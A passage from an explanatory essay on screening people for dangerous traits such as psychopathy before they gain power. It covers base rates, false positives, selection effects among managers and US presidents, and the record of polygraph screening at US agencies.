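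Researchers can also use a statistical procedure to sort people into groups with similar scores, as Skvarc, Patafio and colleagues (2026) did for benevolent and malevolent dispositions in a general population sample. This avoids an explicit cut-off, but like a cut-off, it can divide a smooth continuum into groups, and a researcher still has to decide which group to call dangerous.

The figure of one in a hundred therefore depends partly on how people vary and partly on a conventional cutoff. The next table shows how the choice of cutoff changes what a failed example test implies about the panel's candidate. It assumes, generously, that the test is equally accurate at every cutoff.

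| Population and definition | Base rate | Chance that a flagged person has the trait |
|---|---|---|
| British households, 18 or more | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Spanish adults, strict definitions | 0.55% | 2.7% |
| British households, 13 or more | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Meta-analysis, PCL-R and its versions | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| British households, above 11.3 | 3.6% | 16% |
| Meta-analysis, all instruments | 4.5% | 19% |
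| Meta-analysis, other instruments | 5.4% | 22% |

In every row of the table, a flagged candidate probably does not have the trait. Flags look more reliable further down the table. But where the base rate is higher because the cutoff for the trait is lower, a flag also means less, since most of the additional people who meet the cutoff are only moderately callous.

### How an imperfect test inflates the count

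False positives also distort estimates of the base rate itself. Suppose a researcher gives the example test to 10,000 adults, 1% of whom have the trait. It flags 80 of the 100 people with the trait and 1,584 of the 9,900 without it. If she counts all 1,664 flagged people as having the trait, she will report a prevalence of 16.6%, and she would report 16% even if nobody had it.

She can undo the error if she knows how accurate the test is. Let p again be the true base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, and let q be the share of people the test flags. The flags come from people with the trait and people without it:

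q = ps + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction. Here it gives (0.1664 − 0.16) / (0.80 − 0.16) = 0.0064 / 0.64 = 0.01, which recovers the true 1%.

The correction works badly for rare traits because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In this example, the estimate depends entirely on the 0.64 percentage points by which 16.64% exceeds 16%. If the false positive rate among the people surveyed is actually 17%, but the researcher uses the 16% from the validation study, her corrected estimate will be 2.5% instead of 1%. If the false positive rate is actually 15%, her estimate will be −0.5%, which is impossible. Few psychological tests have a false positive rate known to within one percentage point, even before allowing for differences between groups.

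The corrected estimate is also subject to sampling error. In a random sample of 1,000 people, its 95% interval would run from about −2.6% to 4.6%. Narrowing the interval to half a percentage point either side would require about 52,000 people, more than four times as many as in all 16 samples of the meta-analysis combined. If the test is no better than guessing, s equals f and the formula divides by zero. The correction can show that about 100 of the 10,000 people have the trait, but it can't identify which of the 1,664 flagged people are among them.

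This kind of error could account for the gap between instruments in the meta-analysis. If 1.2% of people are psychopaths and a questionnaire identifies 80% of them, a false positive rate of 4.5% is enough to produce an estimate of 5.4%. But the studies also tested different kinds of people, and the questionnaires may set a lower threshold for psychopathy, so the gap doesn't prove that the questionnaires are wrong and the PCL-R is right. Using the correction would require treating one instrument as correct, and researchers have not agreed on what psychopathy is.

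### From the trait to the act

The example test detects the trait, but the panel wants to know whether the candidate would use the post to do grave harm. A candidate who tests positive might be harmless because the result is wrong, or because she has the trait but would never do such harm.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 1% of people have the trait, and that 1 in 1,000 of those would use catastrophic power if they had it. Suppose also that nobody without the trait would. The 1 in 1,000 is invented for the sake of the arithmetic. Among 10 million people, the example test then gives these results:

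| | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Has the trait and would use the power | 100 | 80 |
| Has the trait but would not | 99,900 | 79,920 |
| Does not have the trait | 9,900,000 | 1,584,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 1,664,000 |

Of the 1,664,000 people flagged, 80 would use catastrophic power, or 1 in 20,800. Before the test the chance was 1 in 100,000, so a flag raises it almost fivefold. In general, the chance that a flagged person would act equals the positive predictive value (here 4.8%) times the share of people with the trait who would act (here 0.1%).

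Better testing can remove only some of the false alarms. A perfect test of the trait would clear all 9.9 million people who do not have it. It would flag the other 100,000, of whom 100 would use the power, so each flagged person would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it. No test of the trait alone can do better, because the remaining 99,900 flagged people also have the trait. To tell them apart from the 100, the panel would need other evidence, such as what a candidate wants or how she has behaved when she had power over others.

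The rule assumes that the people who would act are as likely to be flagged as others with the trait. They might be easier to catch if they are the most extreme cases. If the test caught all 100, the chance that a flagged candidate would act would be about 1 in 17,000. They might also be better liars, and if the test caught only 40 of them, the chance would be about 1 in 42,000. Neither change makes much difference to a flagged candidate, but in the second case the test would miss 60 of the 100.

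The assumption that everyone without the trait is safe matters more when counting the dangerous people the test misses. If 1 in 100,000 of those without the trait would use the power, that adds 99 people to the 100 who have the trait, and the test clears 84% of those 99. Most of the young violent offenders mentioned earlier scored below the PCL-R cut-off, as did 92.5% of the 590 forensic patients in *Adverse childhood events and self-harming behaviours among individuals in Ontario forensic system*.

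### How often people high in psychopathy do serious harm

In the British household survey, people who scored 11 or more on the screening checklist were responsible for 18.7% of the violent incidents but made up only 2.1% of adults in that analysis. (The 2.1% is lower than Coid and Yang's 3.6%, perhaps because the two analyses weighted the sample differently.) Per person, they committed roughly 11 times as many violent acts as everyone else. But 2.1% of 638 adults is about 13 people, and one or two very violent individuals could account for much of that 18.7%. We also can't tell from the share of incidents how many of the 13 were violent. The survey left out prisoners, so it missed many of the people who had done the most harm.

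Berluti and colleagues also found that people with higher psychopathy scores in their American sample had more criminal behaviour. When they looked at separate scales, disinhibition and boldness were associated with it, but meanness was not. Meanness is the closest of the three to what Althaus and Baumann fear, so the callous part of psychopathy may not be what leads people to commit crimes in ordinary life. But with 289 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest association, and a questionnaire about crime would not pick up cruelty that is legal.

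Bayes' theorem gives a rough estimate of how many psychopaths kill. Sanz-García and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 27.8% of homicide offenders scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. If 1.2% of the general population would score that high, psychopaths are about 23 times as likely to kill as the average person (27.8 / 1.2). If 1 adult in 100,000 commits a homicide each year, about the rate in much of western Europe, then about 1 psychopath in 4,300 does, and a little over 1% do so in fifty years of adult life.

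This estimate is crude and depends on the base rate. If only 0.27% of people are psychopaths, as in the strict community studies, fewer psychopaths account for the same number of killings, and the figure for fifty years rises to about 5%. It would also be several times higher in a country with several times as many homicides. On the other hand, the 27.8% may be too high, because the PCL-R counts criminal history toward the score and the people rating a convicted killer know what he did. Under any of these assumptions, most people who reach the cut-off never kill anyone.

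The evidence on sadism comes mainly from laboratory studies. People who score high on sadism questionnaires give louder blasts of noise to a supposed opponent, for example, and troll more online. But Lobbestael and colleagues point out that high scorers do not always behave sadistically when researchers give them the chance, for instance by letting them appear to grind up live insects. Questionnaires and behavioural tests may measure different forms of sadism, and such studies are still few.

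This evidence concerns ordinary violence, crime and laboratory cruelty, and it can't be used to derive the example's figure of 1 in 1,000. The people who would release a virus may not be the ones who start fights when drunk. Surveys of the general population can't show how many people would cause a catastrophe, because hardly anyone surveyed has ever had the power to do so.

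## Does the pursuit of power make dangerous traits commoner among elites?

The panel's candidate has spent years pursuing positions of authority and has beaten other people to them, so the base rate from a household survey may be wrong for her. Dangerous traits could become more common among powerful people in three ways. People with the traits may be more likely to seek power, they may be more likely to win it when they try, or holding power may make people more callous. The first two are forms of selection, and a test at the time of appointment could in principle detect their results, but not a change that happens afterwards.

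Suppose that 100,000 of 10 million adults (1%) have the trait. Of the people without it, 10% pursue high positions and 1 in 100 of those succeed, which puts 9,900 of them in the elite. If people with the trait are twice as likely to pursue such positions and one and a half times as likely to succeed when they do, 20,000 of them try and 300 succeed, so 2.9% of the elite has the trait. But if colleagues tend to recognize the trait, and contenders who have it are only half as likely to succeed as others, 100 of them get in. The base rate in the elite is then 1%, the same as in the population, even though people with the trait are twice as likely to pursue high positions.

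In general, if people with the trait are *a* times as likely as others to seek power, and *b* times as likely to win it once they seek it, the odds that a member of the elite has the trait are *a* × *b* times the odds in the population. Elite membership is therefore evidence about a person, like a test result, with a likelihood ratio of *a* × *b*. In the example, the ratio is 3 without the wary colleagues and 1 with them.

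### A weak correlation and a small elite

Since the trait is a matter of degree, a more realistic model replaces the two groups with two normally distributed variables, T and S, measured in standard deviations from the average. T is a person's level of the trait, and S is their success in gaining power, including the effects of ambition, talent, family and luck. The correlation between T and S is r. The elite is the 1 person in 1,000 with the highest S. A person counts as having the trait if T is above 2.33, which is true of 1% of the population.

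The calculation takes four steps:

1. The top 1 in 1,000 begins at S = 3.09. The average S within this group is φ(3.09) / 0.001 = 3.37, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.
2. A person with success S has an expected trait level of rS, so the average trait level in the elite is 3.37r.
3. People with the same S still differ in T, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).
4. The share of the elite above the line is therefore about 1 − Φ((2.33 − 3.37r) / √(1 − r²)).

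With r = 0.1, the fraction in the last step is (2.33 − 0.34) / 0.995 = 2.00, and 2.3% of a bell curve lies above 2.00. With r = 0.3, the fraction is (2.33 − 1.01) / 0.954 = 1.38, which gives 8.4%. The formula treats everyone in the elite as equally successful. Allowing for differences in their success raises the 8.4% to 8.5% and leaves the 2.3% unchanged.

| Correlation between trait and success | Share of the elite with the trait | Odds multiplied by | Chance that a flagged member has the trait |
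|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.4% | 0.4 | 1.8% |
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 4.8 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 8.5% | 9 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 30 | 60% |

The last column applies the example test and assumes that it works as well on the elite as on everyone else.

A correlation of 0.1 is very weak. It accounts for 1% of the variation in success, and more than a third of the elite would still be below the population average on the trait. Nobody could notice it by watching who gets promoted. Yet it more than doubles the share of the elite above the line, because the bell curve falls so steeply at its edge that a small shift of the whole curve changes that share by a large factor. The factor grows as the trait becomes more extreme. A level of the trait found in 1 person in 10,000 is 3.4 times as common in the elite if the correlation is 0.1, and about 23 times as common if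 it is 0.3.

The trait is also less concentrated in a larger elite. In the top 10% of the population, a correlation of 0.1 raises the share with the trait only from 1% to about 1.5%. If the same correlation held at every level of power, findings about middle managers could therefore understate how common the trait is among heads of government. Even a strong effect leaves most people with the trait outside the elite. At a correlation of 0.3, about 1 in 120 of them reaches it, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the whole population.

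People usually reach the top through several rounds of selection. Suppose there are three rounds, each a fresh contest that promotes 1 person in 10 and whose result correlates with the trait at 0.1. The final group is again 1 in 1,000, but about 3.4% of its members have the trait, compared with 2.3% after a single contest that promotes 1 in 1,000. At a correlation of 0.3 per round, the share is about 17% instead of 8.5%. When the correlation is low, luck mostly decides a single contest, but over three contests it partly averages out and the small advantage adds up.

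This compounding is easy to overstate. If the later rounds only rank people again on the same record, three rounds have the same effect as one. If one round favours the trait and the next penalises it equally, the two effects roughly cancel. A correlation between the trait and a person's final success already includes every round, so compounding it would count the rounds twice.

The model's weakest assumption is that the relationship is the same at the extremes as in the middle. Researchers estimate r from ordinary people with ordinary scores. If a little callousness helps a career but a lot ruins it, r could be positive even though extremely callous people are rarer in the elite than outside it. The model shows that a weak correlation can still make extreme traits more common among elites, but measuring their actual share requires studies of people who hold power.

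### How many managers are psychopaths?

The best-known study is *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010). Paul Babiak, a consultant to seven companies in the United States, assessed 203 people whom the companies had chosen for management development programmes. They ranged from professionals with no subordinates (45 people) to presidents and chief executives of companies or divisions (21). Babiak scored the PCL-R himself, using personnel files and notes from his meetings with the participants and their colleagues. Two items about criminal history did not apply, so he scaled the other 18 up to the usual total of 40.

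Eight of the 203 participants (3.9%) scored 30 or more, the usual cut-off, and nine (4.4%) scored 25 or more. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.9% figure is about 2% to 7.6%.

Other accounts often give 3% instead. According to *Workplace psychopathy* (Fradera, 2013), a summary of a review by Sarah Francis Smith and Scott Lilienfeld, the common claim that 3% of managers are psychopaths, compared with 1% of the population, rests on a single study. Babiak and colleagues did report a figure of 3%. To compare the managers with a community sample that had taken the 12-item screening version, they multiplied the managers' scores by 24/40, and reported that 3% of managers and 0.2% of the community sample reached the screening version's cut-off of 18. A score of 30 converts to exactly 18, so the same eight people should have qualified, and they did not explain why the percentage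 fell. The 0.2% is one person out of 514, so the apparent fifteenfold difference is very uncertain.

The comparison also fits the bell-curve model poorly. The managers' average was slightly lower than the community sample's, at 2.2 points against 2.7 on the screening scale. If a shift of the whole curve had raised the share from 0.2% to 3%, the managers' average would have been about one standard deviation higher than the community sample's. Four out of five managers scored between 0 and 3 on the full 40-point checklist, and a handful scored above 30, with few in between. If this pattern is real, companies mostly promote people with very little of the trait but let in a few with a great deal of it, and a correlation calculated across all managers would not reveal those few.

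The gap may not be real, because a single rater produced all the scores. *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) calls the results preliminary for this reason, and because the rater knew other things about the participants that could have influenced him. A consultant who decides early that someone is a psychopath may then score every item high, which would produce this kind of gap. The sample was also not random, because the companies chose who went on the programmes and knew that Babiak was interested in problem employees.

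Within the sample, psychopathy had almost no correlation with rank (r = 0.02), which does not support Fradera's report that high scorers tended to hold higher positions. The article does say that most high scorers held high-ranking positions. Two of the nine who scored 25 or more were vice-presidents, but that is about the same proportion as in the whole sample (51 of 203). The near-zero correlation is evidence against selection in the upper ranks, though not strong evidence. With 203 people, its 95% interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.16, which includes 0.1, a correlation that would more than double the base rate in a small elite. Everyone in the sample had also already passed some selection, which tends to weaken any remaining correlation.

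Sanz-García and colleagues combined Babiak's study with two others and estimated that 12.9% of people in organisations are psychopaths, compared with 1.9% in community samples. The interval around the 12.9% runs from 3.2% to 24.7%, and the three samples contain only 668 people. One of the added samples was 204 workers at an Australian advertising agency, of whom fewer than a tenth were senior managers and nearly half were low-level employees. The other was 261 people who worked in purchasing and supply. The 12.9% therefore includes many people outside any elite, and it mixes different measures of psychopathy because each study used a different instrument.

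The claim that one in five chief executives is a psychopath comes from the study of supply workers. The Australian Psychological Society's *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says* (2016) reported that 21% of them had "clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits", and compared this rate to that of prisoners. HR Grapevine's *1 in 5 CEOs are psychopaths, claims report* (2016) called these corporate professionals chief executives in its headline. HR Grapevine says they worked in the United States, but Sanz-García and colleagues list them as members of an Australian organisation.

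According to Retraction Watch (2018), a journal retracted a review article that made the one-in-five claim in June 2017, at the request of its authors, Nathan Brooks and Katarina Fritzon, and their university, Bond University. The journal gave no reason in its notice, but Fritzon said that she had mistakenly paraphrased part of another student's thesis, thinking it was Brooks's. The retraction did not result from anyone finding a fault in the data, so it is little evidence about whether the 21% is right.

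The problem with the 21% figure is its low cut-off, a questionnaire score 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which 6.7% of people in general would reach. The supply workers reached it at about three times that rate, not twenty times. Shifting the whole distribution of scores up by 0.7 standard deviations would be enough to produce the 21%, and would put about 5% of the workers above the score that 1% of the population exceeds. That would still be a large difference, if the sample were typical of its profession.

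### Who seeks power, and who wins it?

Studies of people already in their jobs cannot separate ambition from success. Studying students is a rough way to look at ambition alone, because they have chosen a career but have not yet risen in it. Sanz-García and colleagues cite a study in which business students scored higher than psychology students on all four parts of a psychopathy questionnaire. This fits the idea that people with psychopathic traits seek careers that lead to power and money, but the difference could also arise if psychology attracts unusually kind people. Wanting to study business is also very different from wanting to command a nuclear arsenal, so the result may not apply to people who seek that kind of power.

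Surveys of occupations are harder to interpret. Sanz-García and colleagues describe an online survey of 5,400 people in which chief executives had some of the highest average psychopathy scores, along with lawyers, salespeople and surgeons. But the top ten also included priests, chefs and civil servants. In another survey, with 3,388 valid responses, people in management scored higher than others. Both results are averages of self-reported traits, so they cannot show how many people in each occupation have extreme levels.

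There are good reasons to expect some dangerous people to do well in contests for power. *In Search of the Psychopathic Leader* (Palmen, 2021) describes a theory, which goes back to Hare, that the qualities companies want in a leader outwardly resemble some features of psychopathy. Babiak and colleagues give examples: interviewers may mistake grandiosity for confidence, manipulativeness for persuasiveness, and a lack of feeling for coolness under pressure. Among the managers they studied, those with higher psychopathy scores tended to get better ratings for communication (a correlation of 0.33) and strategic thinking (0.30).

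The broadest evidence comes from *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019), a meta-analysis of 92 independent samples. People with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, but the correlation was weak. As leaders, they were slightly less effective and clearly less likely to lead by inspiring others. In a summary for general readers, Landay and Harms write that the tendency to become leaders is nowhere near as strong as media accounts suggest. They also report that this tendency appears among men, while women with psychopathic tendencies were less likely to be rated effective.

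Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of around 0.1 weak. In the selection model, a correlation of that size would raise the base rate from 1% to about 2.3% in an elite of 1 in 1,000. So a finding that sounds reassuring about leaders in general is compatible with the trait being twice as common among the most powerful. Such studies don't establish that it is, because "becoming a leader" in them seldom means becoming one of the most powerful people in a country. Landay and Harms also found signs that leaders may be most effective when their psychopathic tendencies are moderate. If moderate tendencies are also best for winning promotion, people with extreme tendencies gain less than the correlation implies.

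According to *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, narcissists are also more likely to become leaders but are no more effective in the role, and extraversion can explain why they rise. This explanation doesn't change the base rate, because an elite has just as many narcissists whether it promotes them for being outgoing or for being vain.

### American presidents

Lilienfeld and colleagues studied the smallest elite with usable data, the 42 American presidents up to George W. Bush. In earlier research, 121 biographers, journalists and scholars had filled in a 240-item personality questionnaire about presidents they knew a lot about, describing each man as he was in the five years before he took office. Lilienfeld and colleagues used formulas from other studies to convert these answers into scores for four aspects of psychopathy, and compared the presidents' average scores with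 those of ordinary people whom observers had rated on the same questionnaire.

| Aspect of psychopathy | Presidents' average above the norm, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Fearless dominance (boldness, charm, calm under stress) | 0.42 |
| Interpersonal and emotional core (lack of guilt, narcissism, glibness) | 0.74 |
| Impulsive antisociality (egocentricity, poor self-control, blaming others) | 0.06 |
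| Impulsive and antisocial lifestyle | 0.13 |

Presidents were bolder than average and scored higher on the interpersonal and emotional core, but they were about as impulsive as other people. The higher core scores are more worrying because the core is close to what Althaus and Baumann fear. If presidents' scores followed a bell curve with the same spread as the general population's, the shift of 0.74 standard deviations in core scores would put 5.6% of presidents above a threshold that 1% of the population exceeds. The shift in boldness would put 2.8% above the equivalent threshold.

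These percentages are only illustrations, since 5.6% of 42 is about two people. Sampling error alone makes each difference uncertain by about 0.3 either way. The experts also disagreed with one another, most about the core, where the average correlation between two experts' ratings of the same president was 0.31. The questionnaire was designed for people who know the subject personally, such as relatives and friends. A biographer who works from archives may be more willing than they are to call a politician devious.

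The ratings cover the years before the presidency, so the results should reflect selection rather than the effects of being president. The separation is imperfect, because many presidents had already held high office by then and the experts made their ratings knowing how each presidency turned out.

Presidents who scored higher on boldness, or fearless dominance, received better ratings from historians for overall performance, persuasiveness and handling of crises. The effects were modest, with boldness accounting for about 4% of the variation in overall performance. Presidents who scored higher on the impulsive traits faced more impeachment resolutions in Congress and were more tolerant of unethical behaviour among subordinates. Boldness correlated only weakly (0.16) with the interpersonal and emotional core of psychopathy, so a bold president was not much more likely than a timid one to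 be callous.

### What could keep dangerous people out?

Some evidence, however, suggests that selection can make Machiavellians rarer among leaders. *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* (2019) found that leaders were less Machiavellian, more agreeable and more dominant than other people. After adjustment for the overlap between traits, only extraversion, openness and dominance still predicted who became a leader, but the unadjusted comparison is the relevant one for the base rate.

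Poor work is the most obvious reason people with dangerous traits might fail to reach the elite. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples with nearly 44,000 people and found that people higher in Machiavellianism or psychopathy consistently performed worse at work. PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* describes a newer meta-analysis, with 166 samples published up to 2024, that found the same for psychopathy. Organisations that promote people for good work should therefore promote fewer psychopaths. *Misconceptions regarding psychopathic personality* (2013) notes that some researchers doubt whether the core features of psychopathy help anyone to succeed, and calls the existence of successful psychopaths controversial.

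A filter only works if the people who decide on promotions use it. Among Babiak and colleagues' managers, psychopathy correlated at −0.71 with ratings as a team player and −0.41 with the supervisor's performance appraisal. The companies had these ratings and appraisals but still put the high scorers on programmes for future leaders. During the study, the companies formally disciplined two high scorers but kept them on, while the two people they dismissed for poor performance had not scored high. Four cases are too few to prove anything, but they fit Landay and Harms's conclusion that organisations fail to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies.

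The filters that remove people with dangerous traits may also be weaker at senior levels. According to Fradera, psychopathy has an even smaller effect on work outcomes among people in positions of authority, contrary to the idea that nasty people rise for a while and then fail. Dismissals and criminal convictions also mostly catch impulsive people, not the self-controlled ones who worry Althaus and Baumann most.

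There is even less evidence on whether holding office changes people. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes a study that applied the PCL-R to six chief executives of companies that ended in scandal, among them Jeffrey Skilling of Enron and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers. The study concludes that a company's weak ethical safeguards let an executive's dark tendencies affect his behaviour, which then weakens the safeguards further. It cannot show how often this happens, because it covered only six executives, chosen because of their scandals, and did not compare them with executives of honest companies. But if the job releases these tendencies more than it creates them, as the study suggests, a test before appointment might still detect them.

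It seems more likely than not that leaders, at least male ones, have a higher rate of psychopathy than the general population, but the size of the difference is unknown. A correlation of 0.1 and a starting rate of 1% would give a rate of about 2% in a small elite, while Babiak's study of managers suggests about 4%. Neither figure comes from applicants for very powerful positions. The 12.9% figure is better treated as an extreme case than as an estimate for leaders.

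### What a flag means for a leader

If the example test is equally accurate for leaders, a higher base rate among them makes its flags considerably more likely to be correct. The table below shows results for 10,000 candidates.

| Base rate | With the trait and flagged | Without the trait and flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (PCL-R studies of the general population) | 96 | 1,581 | 6% |
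| 3.9% (Babiak's managers) | 312 | 1,538 | 17% |
| 12.9% (organisations, pooled) | 1,032 | 1,394 | 43% |

In the middle row, the screen wrongly flags about five people for each one it rightly flags, compared with 16 or 17 in the first row. Even at a base rate of 12.9%, which is almost certainly too high for psychopathy as the PCL-R defines it, a flagged candidate is more likely than not to be harmless.

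This calculation multiplies two likelihood ratios, one for being in the elite and one for failing the test. That is valid only if, among harmless people, being in the elite is unrelated to failing the test. The two may be related, because harmless leaders, like some dangerous people, tend to be bold, ambitious and hard to frighten. A test that counts these qualities as signs of danger will flag a larger share of harmless leaders than of harmless people in general.

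The study behind the one-in-five claim used the total score on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire on which fearless dominance is one of the two main dimensions. Some of the 21% could therefore have owed part of their score to confidence and calm under stress, which few employers would regard as warning signs.

On the example test's bell curves, the cut-off lies about one standard deviation above the average score of harmless people in the validation study, so 16% of them exceed it. If harmless leaders scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on average, which is how far presidents exceeded the norm for boldness, the cut-off would be only 0.57 standard deviations above their average, and 28% of them would exceed it. If sensitivity stayed at 80%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 5 to 2.9.

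| Base rate | False positive rate 16% | False positive rate 28% | False positive rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 2.3% | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| 3.9% | 17% | 10% | 8% |
| 12.9% | 43% | 30% | 23% |

The entries are positive predictive values. At a base rate of 3.9%, the rise in the false positive rate to 28% cancels a good part of the gain from the higher base rate, but a flagged leader is still more likely to have the trait than a flagged member of the public. The false positive rate would have to reach about 53%, more than three times its original level, to cancel the gain completely. If selection raises the base rate only from 1% to 2.3%, a false positive rate of 37% is enough to do so.

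Dangerous leaders may be bolder too, in which case the test would catch more of them. If their scores also rise by 0.42, sensitivity increases from 80% to about 90%, but the positive predictive value at a base rate of 3.9% is only 11% instead of 10%. The additional true positives hardly make up for the additional false positives.

A test designer could leave out boldness, which had little to do with callousness among the presidents, so the test would lose little information about callousness. Alternatively, the designer could measure harmless leaders separately and raise the cut-off until it again flagged 16% of them. If dangerous leaders score no higher than other dangerous people, the higher cut-off would reduce sensitivity to about 66%, and the positive predictive value at a base rate of 3.9% would be 14%. Either solution requires a validation study on leaders, which would probably be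 hard to carry out, since Babiak describes difficulty in getting companies to cooperate.

Sensitivity could also fall because people with the trait who reach the final round for a powerful post have already passed years of interviews, references and appraisals, and are probably better than most at making a good impression. Suppose the test flags only half of these people and 28% of harmless leaders. Its likelihood ratio is then 1.8. At a base rate of 3.9%, a flagged candidate has a 7% chance of having the trait, about the same as a flagged adult from the general population.

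## What has happened when institutions screened for rare threats?

The figures for the panel's candidate come from a hypothetical test. Institutions have also run real screens for spies, terrorists, violent offenders and people at risk of suicide, and some have published how many people they flagged and what they later learned about them. Polygraph screening in the United States has one of the longest records.

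### How accurate is the polygraph?

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. The examiner looks for stronger reactions to relevant questions than to comparison questions. A relevant question might ask whether the person has had unauthorised foreign contacts. No reaction is unique to lying, so a truthful person who is frightened or angry can appear to be lying.

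The National Research Council found 52 laboratory datasets on polygraph testing, with 3,099 examinations, that met its minimum standards. In most of these studies, some volunteers committed a mock crime and then lied about it. The median accuracy index was 0.86, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.81 to 0.91. The polygraph therefore does better than chance, at least with people who have not learned to beat it. But among the studies that wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100%. Later studies were no more accurate than earlier ones.

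An accuracy index of 0.86 is slightly worse than the example test's 0.9. If the scores of liars and truthful people form two bell curves of equal width, a test with this index set to catch 80% of liars would wrongly flag about 25% of truthful people, giving a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. With one spy per 1,000 employees, it would flag about 300 innocent people for each spy it caught.

The Council expected the polygraph to do worse than this in real use. Medical tests usually do, because developers try them first on clear-cut cases and under good conditions. Seven studies of real criminal investigations gave a median accuracy index of 0.89, but they share a bias. Researchers can score a real case only if they know who was guilty, and they often know because the suspect confessed. Suppose that 100 guilty suspects take the test and 60 fail. Examiners press those 60, and 30 confess. The 40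 who passed go home, and the police later prove the guilt of only 2 of them. The researchers can then count only 32 suspects as guilty, 30 of whom failed, so they report a sensitivity of 94% when the true figure is 60%.

Screening is even harder than investigating a crime because the examiner has no particular event to ask about. The questions have to be general, and an honest employee may not know whether a forgotten screen lock counts as a security violation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the Council found only one field study relevant to the accuracy of screening job applicants, and it was flawed. The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, attributes this to a lack of research funding. It cites 80 research projects with accuracy between 80% and 98%, most of them about specific events, and argues that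 the same bodily reactions should work about as well in screening. That argument does not account for the vaguer questions used in screening.

Nobody knows how rare spies are. The National Research Council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. If there were really ten such spies, the base rate would be 1 in 10,000. An agent who failed a test with a likelihood ratio of 3.3 would then have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being a spy.

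### What the agencies' flags were worth

Most agencies flag far fewer people than this arithmetic suggests. The Department of Defense's *Annual Polygraph Report to Congress* for 1999 covers 8,289 people who took a screening test about espionage, sabotage and terrorism. Of these, 8,088 showed no significant reaction and disclosed nothing of substance. The other 201 reacted, gave unclear results or volunteered information. Officials cleared 187 of them, had not finished reviewing 13, and denied or withdrew one person's access.

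Almost all of these flags depended on what people admitted. For 189 of the 201, examiners recorded admissions and then settled every issue in the person's favour. They ultimately judged only eight people deceptive, seven of whom had also admitted something. Most admissions concerned unauthorised foreign contacts or classified papers taken home, sometimes to finish a briefing. A few were more serious. One man had doctored his evaluations of a country he sympathised with and said he wanted to defect to Cuba. Another had given a foreign country restricted technology to win business. The Department pointed out that earlier interviews and investigations had uncovered none of this. None of the cases it summarised from the screening programme involved a confirmed spy.

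The share of people who fail to pass varies enormously between programmes:

| People tested | Number | Share not passed |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department screening, 1999 | 8,289 | 2.4% |
| Defense Department screening, reported in 2001 | 8,784 | 3.3% |
| FBI staff after a spy case, 2002 | 700 | under 1% unresolved |
| Defense Department screening, 2010–11 | 41,057 | about 6% |
| Applicants to the border agency, before changes | not given | 75% |
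| Applicants to the border agency, after changes | not given | 60% |

The last two rows are for US Customs and Border Protection. GAO, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that pass rates generally improved after the agency changed its examination, including by relaxing its rules on past marijuana use. FEDmanager's *CBP Still Not Meeting Hiring Goals Despite Changes* puts the rise at 25% to 40%. Applicants had probably not become more honest. The share of people who fail depends heavily on which questions an agency asks and which answers it accepts, so it is a poor guide to how many dangerous people there are.

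Flagging fewer people means missing more spies. Suppose that all 201 people flagged in 1999 were harmless and that the test had the median accuracy found in the laboratory studies. On the two bell curves, a cut-off that flags 2.4% of harmless people would then catch about a third of the spies. With an accuracy index of 0.8, it would catch about a fifth. The Council concluded from such figures that most major security threats who took these tests would pass.

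Agencies have also done little with some of the results they could not resolve. A study by contractors for the Department of Defense (2011) examined what happened to people who kept failing the test but admitted nothing. In the intelligence agencies, they usually kept their access under a conditional clearance. Months often passed between tests, and most of the cases reviewed involved little investigation beyond interviews. Letting people keep their access protects innocent people from losing their jobs over a false positive, but the test can do little to protect secrets if officials neither act on a flag nor investigate it.

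Ordinary checks may find much of the same information. The 2011 study cites earlier research in which three sources (the applicant's form, an interview and a credit check) identified 87% to 95% of the cases with potential problems. The form relies on applicants' honesty, though, and another study found that about 38% of people who had to report a criminal record left it out. National Security Agency polygraph examiners, who ask about crime as well as espionage, obtained 1,555 admissions in five months, 85 of them about counterintelligence. The National Research Council found essentially no evidence on whether the polygraph improves predictions once the results of other checks are known.

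### The Department of Energy changes its policy

The Council had been asked about scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories. It concluded that polygraph screening there forced a choice between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats, and that the test was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

The Department of Energy had started screening in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first programme tested about 800 people. Congress then expanded it twice, so that it could cover more than 20,000. Many of the scientists objected. False positives had already caused harm at other agencies. The CIA at one time had several hundred officers with unresolved results and sidelined some of them for years. A commission on FBI security said the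 effect on morale was devastating.

After the Council reported, the Department at first proposed to keep its programme. It argued that the Council had objected to using the polygraph as the only basis for a decision, whereas the Department used it to decide whom to investigate. This answers part of the criticism, since an investigation can clear an innocent employee who fails the test, but it doesn't address the problem of a spy who passes.

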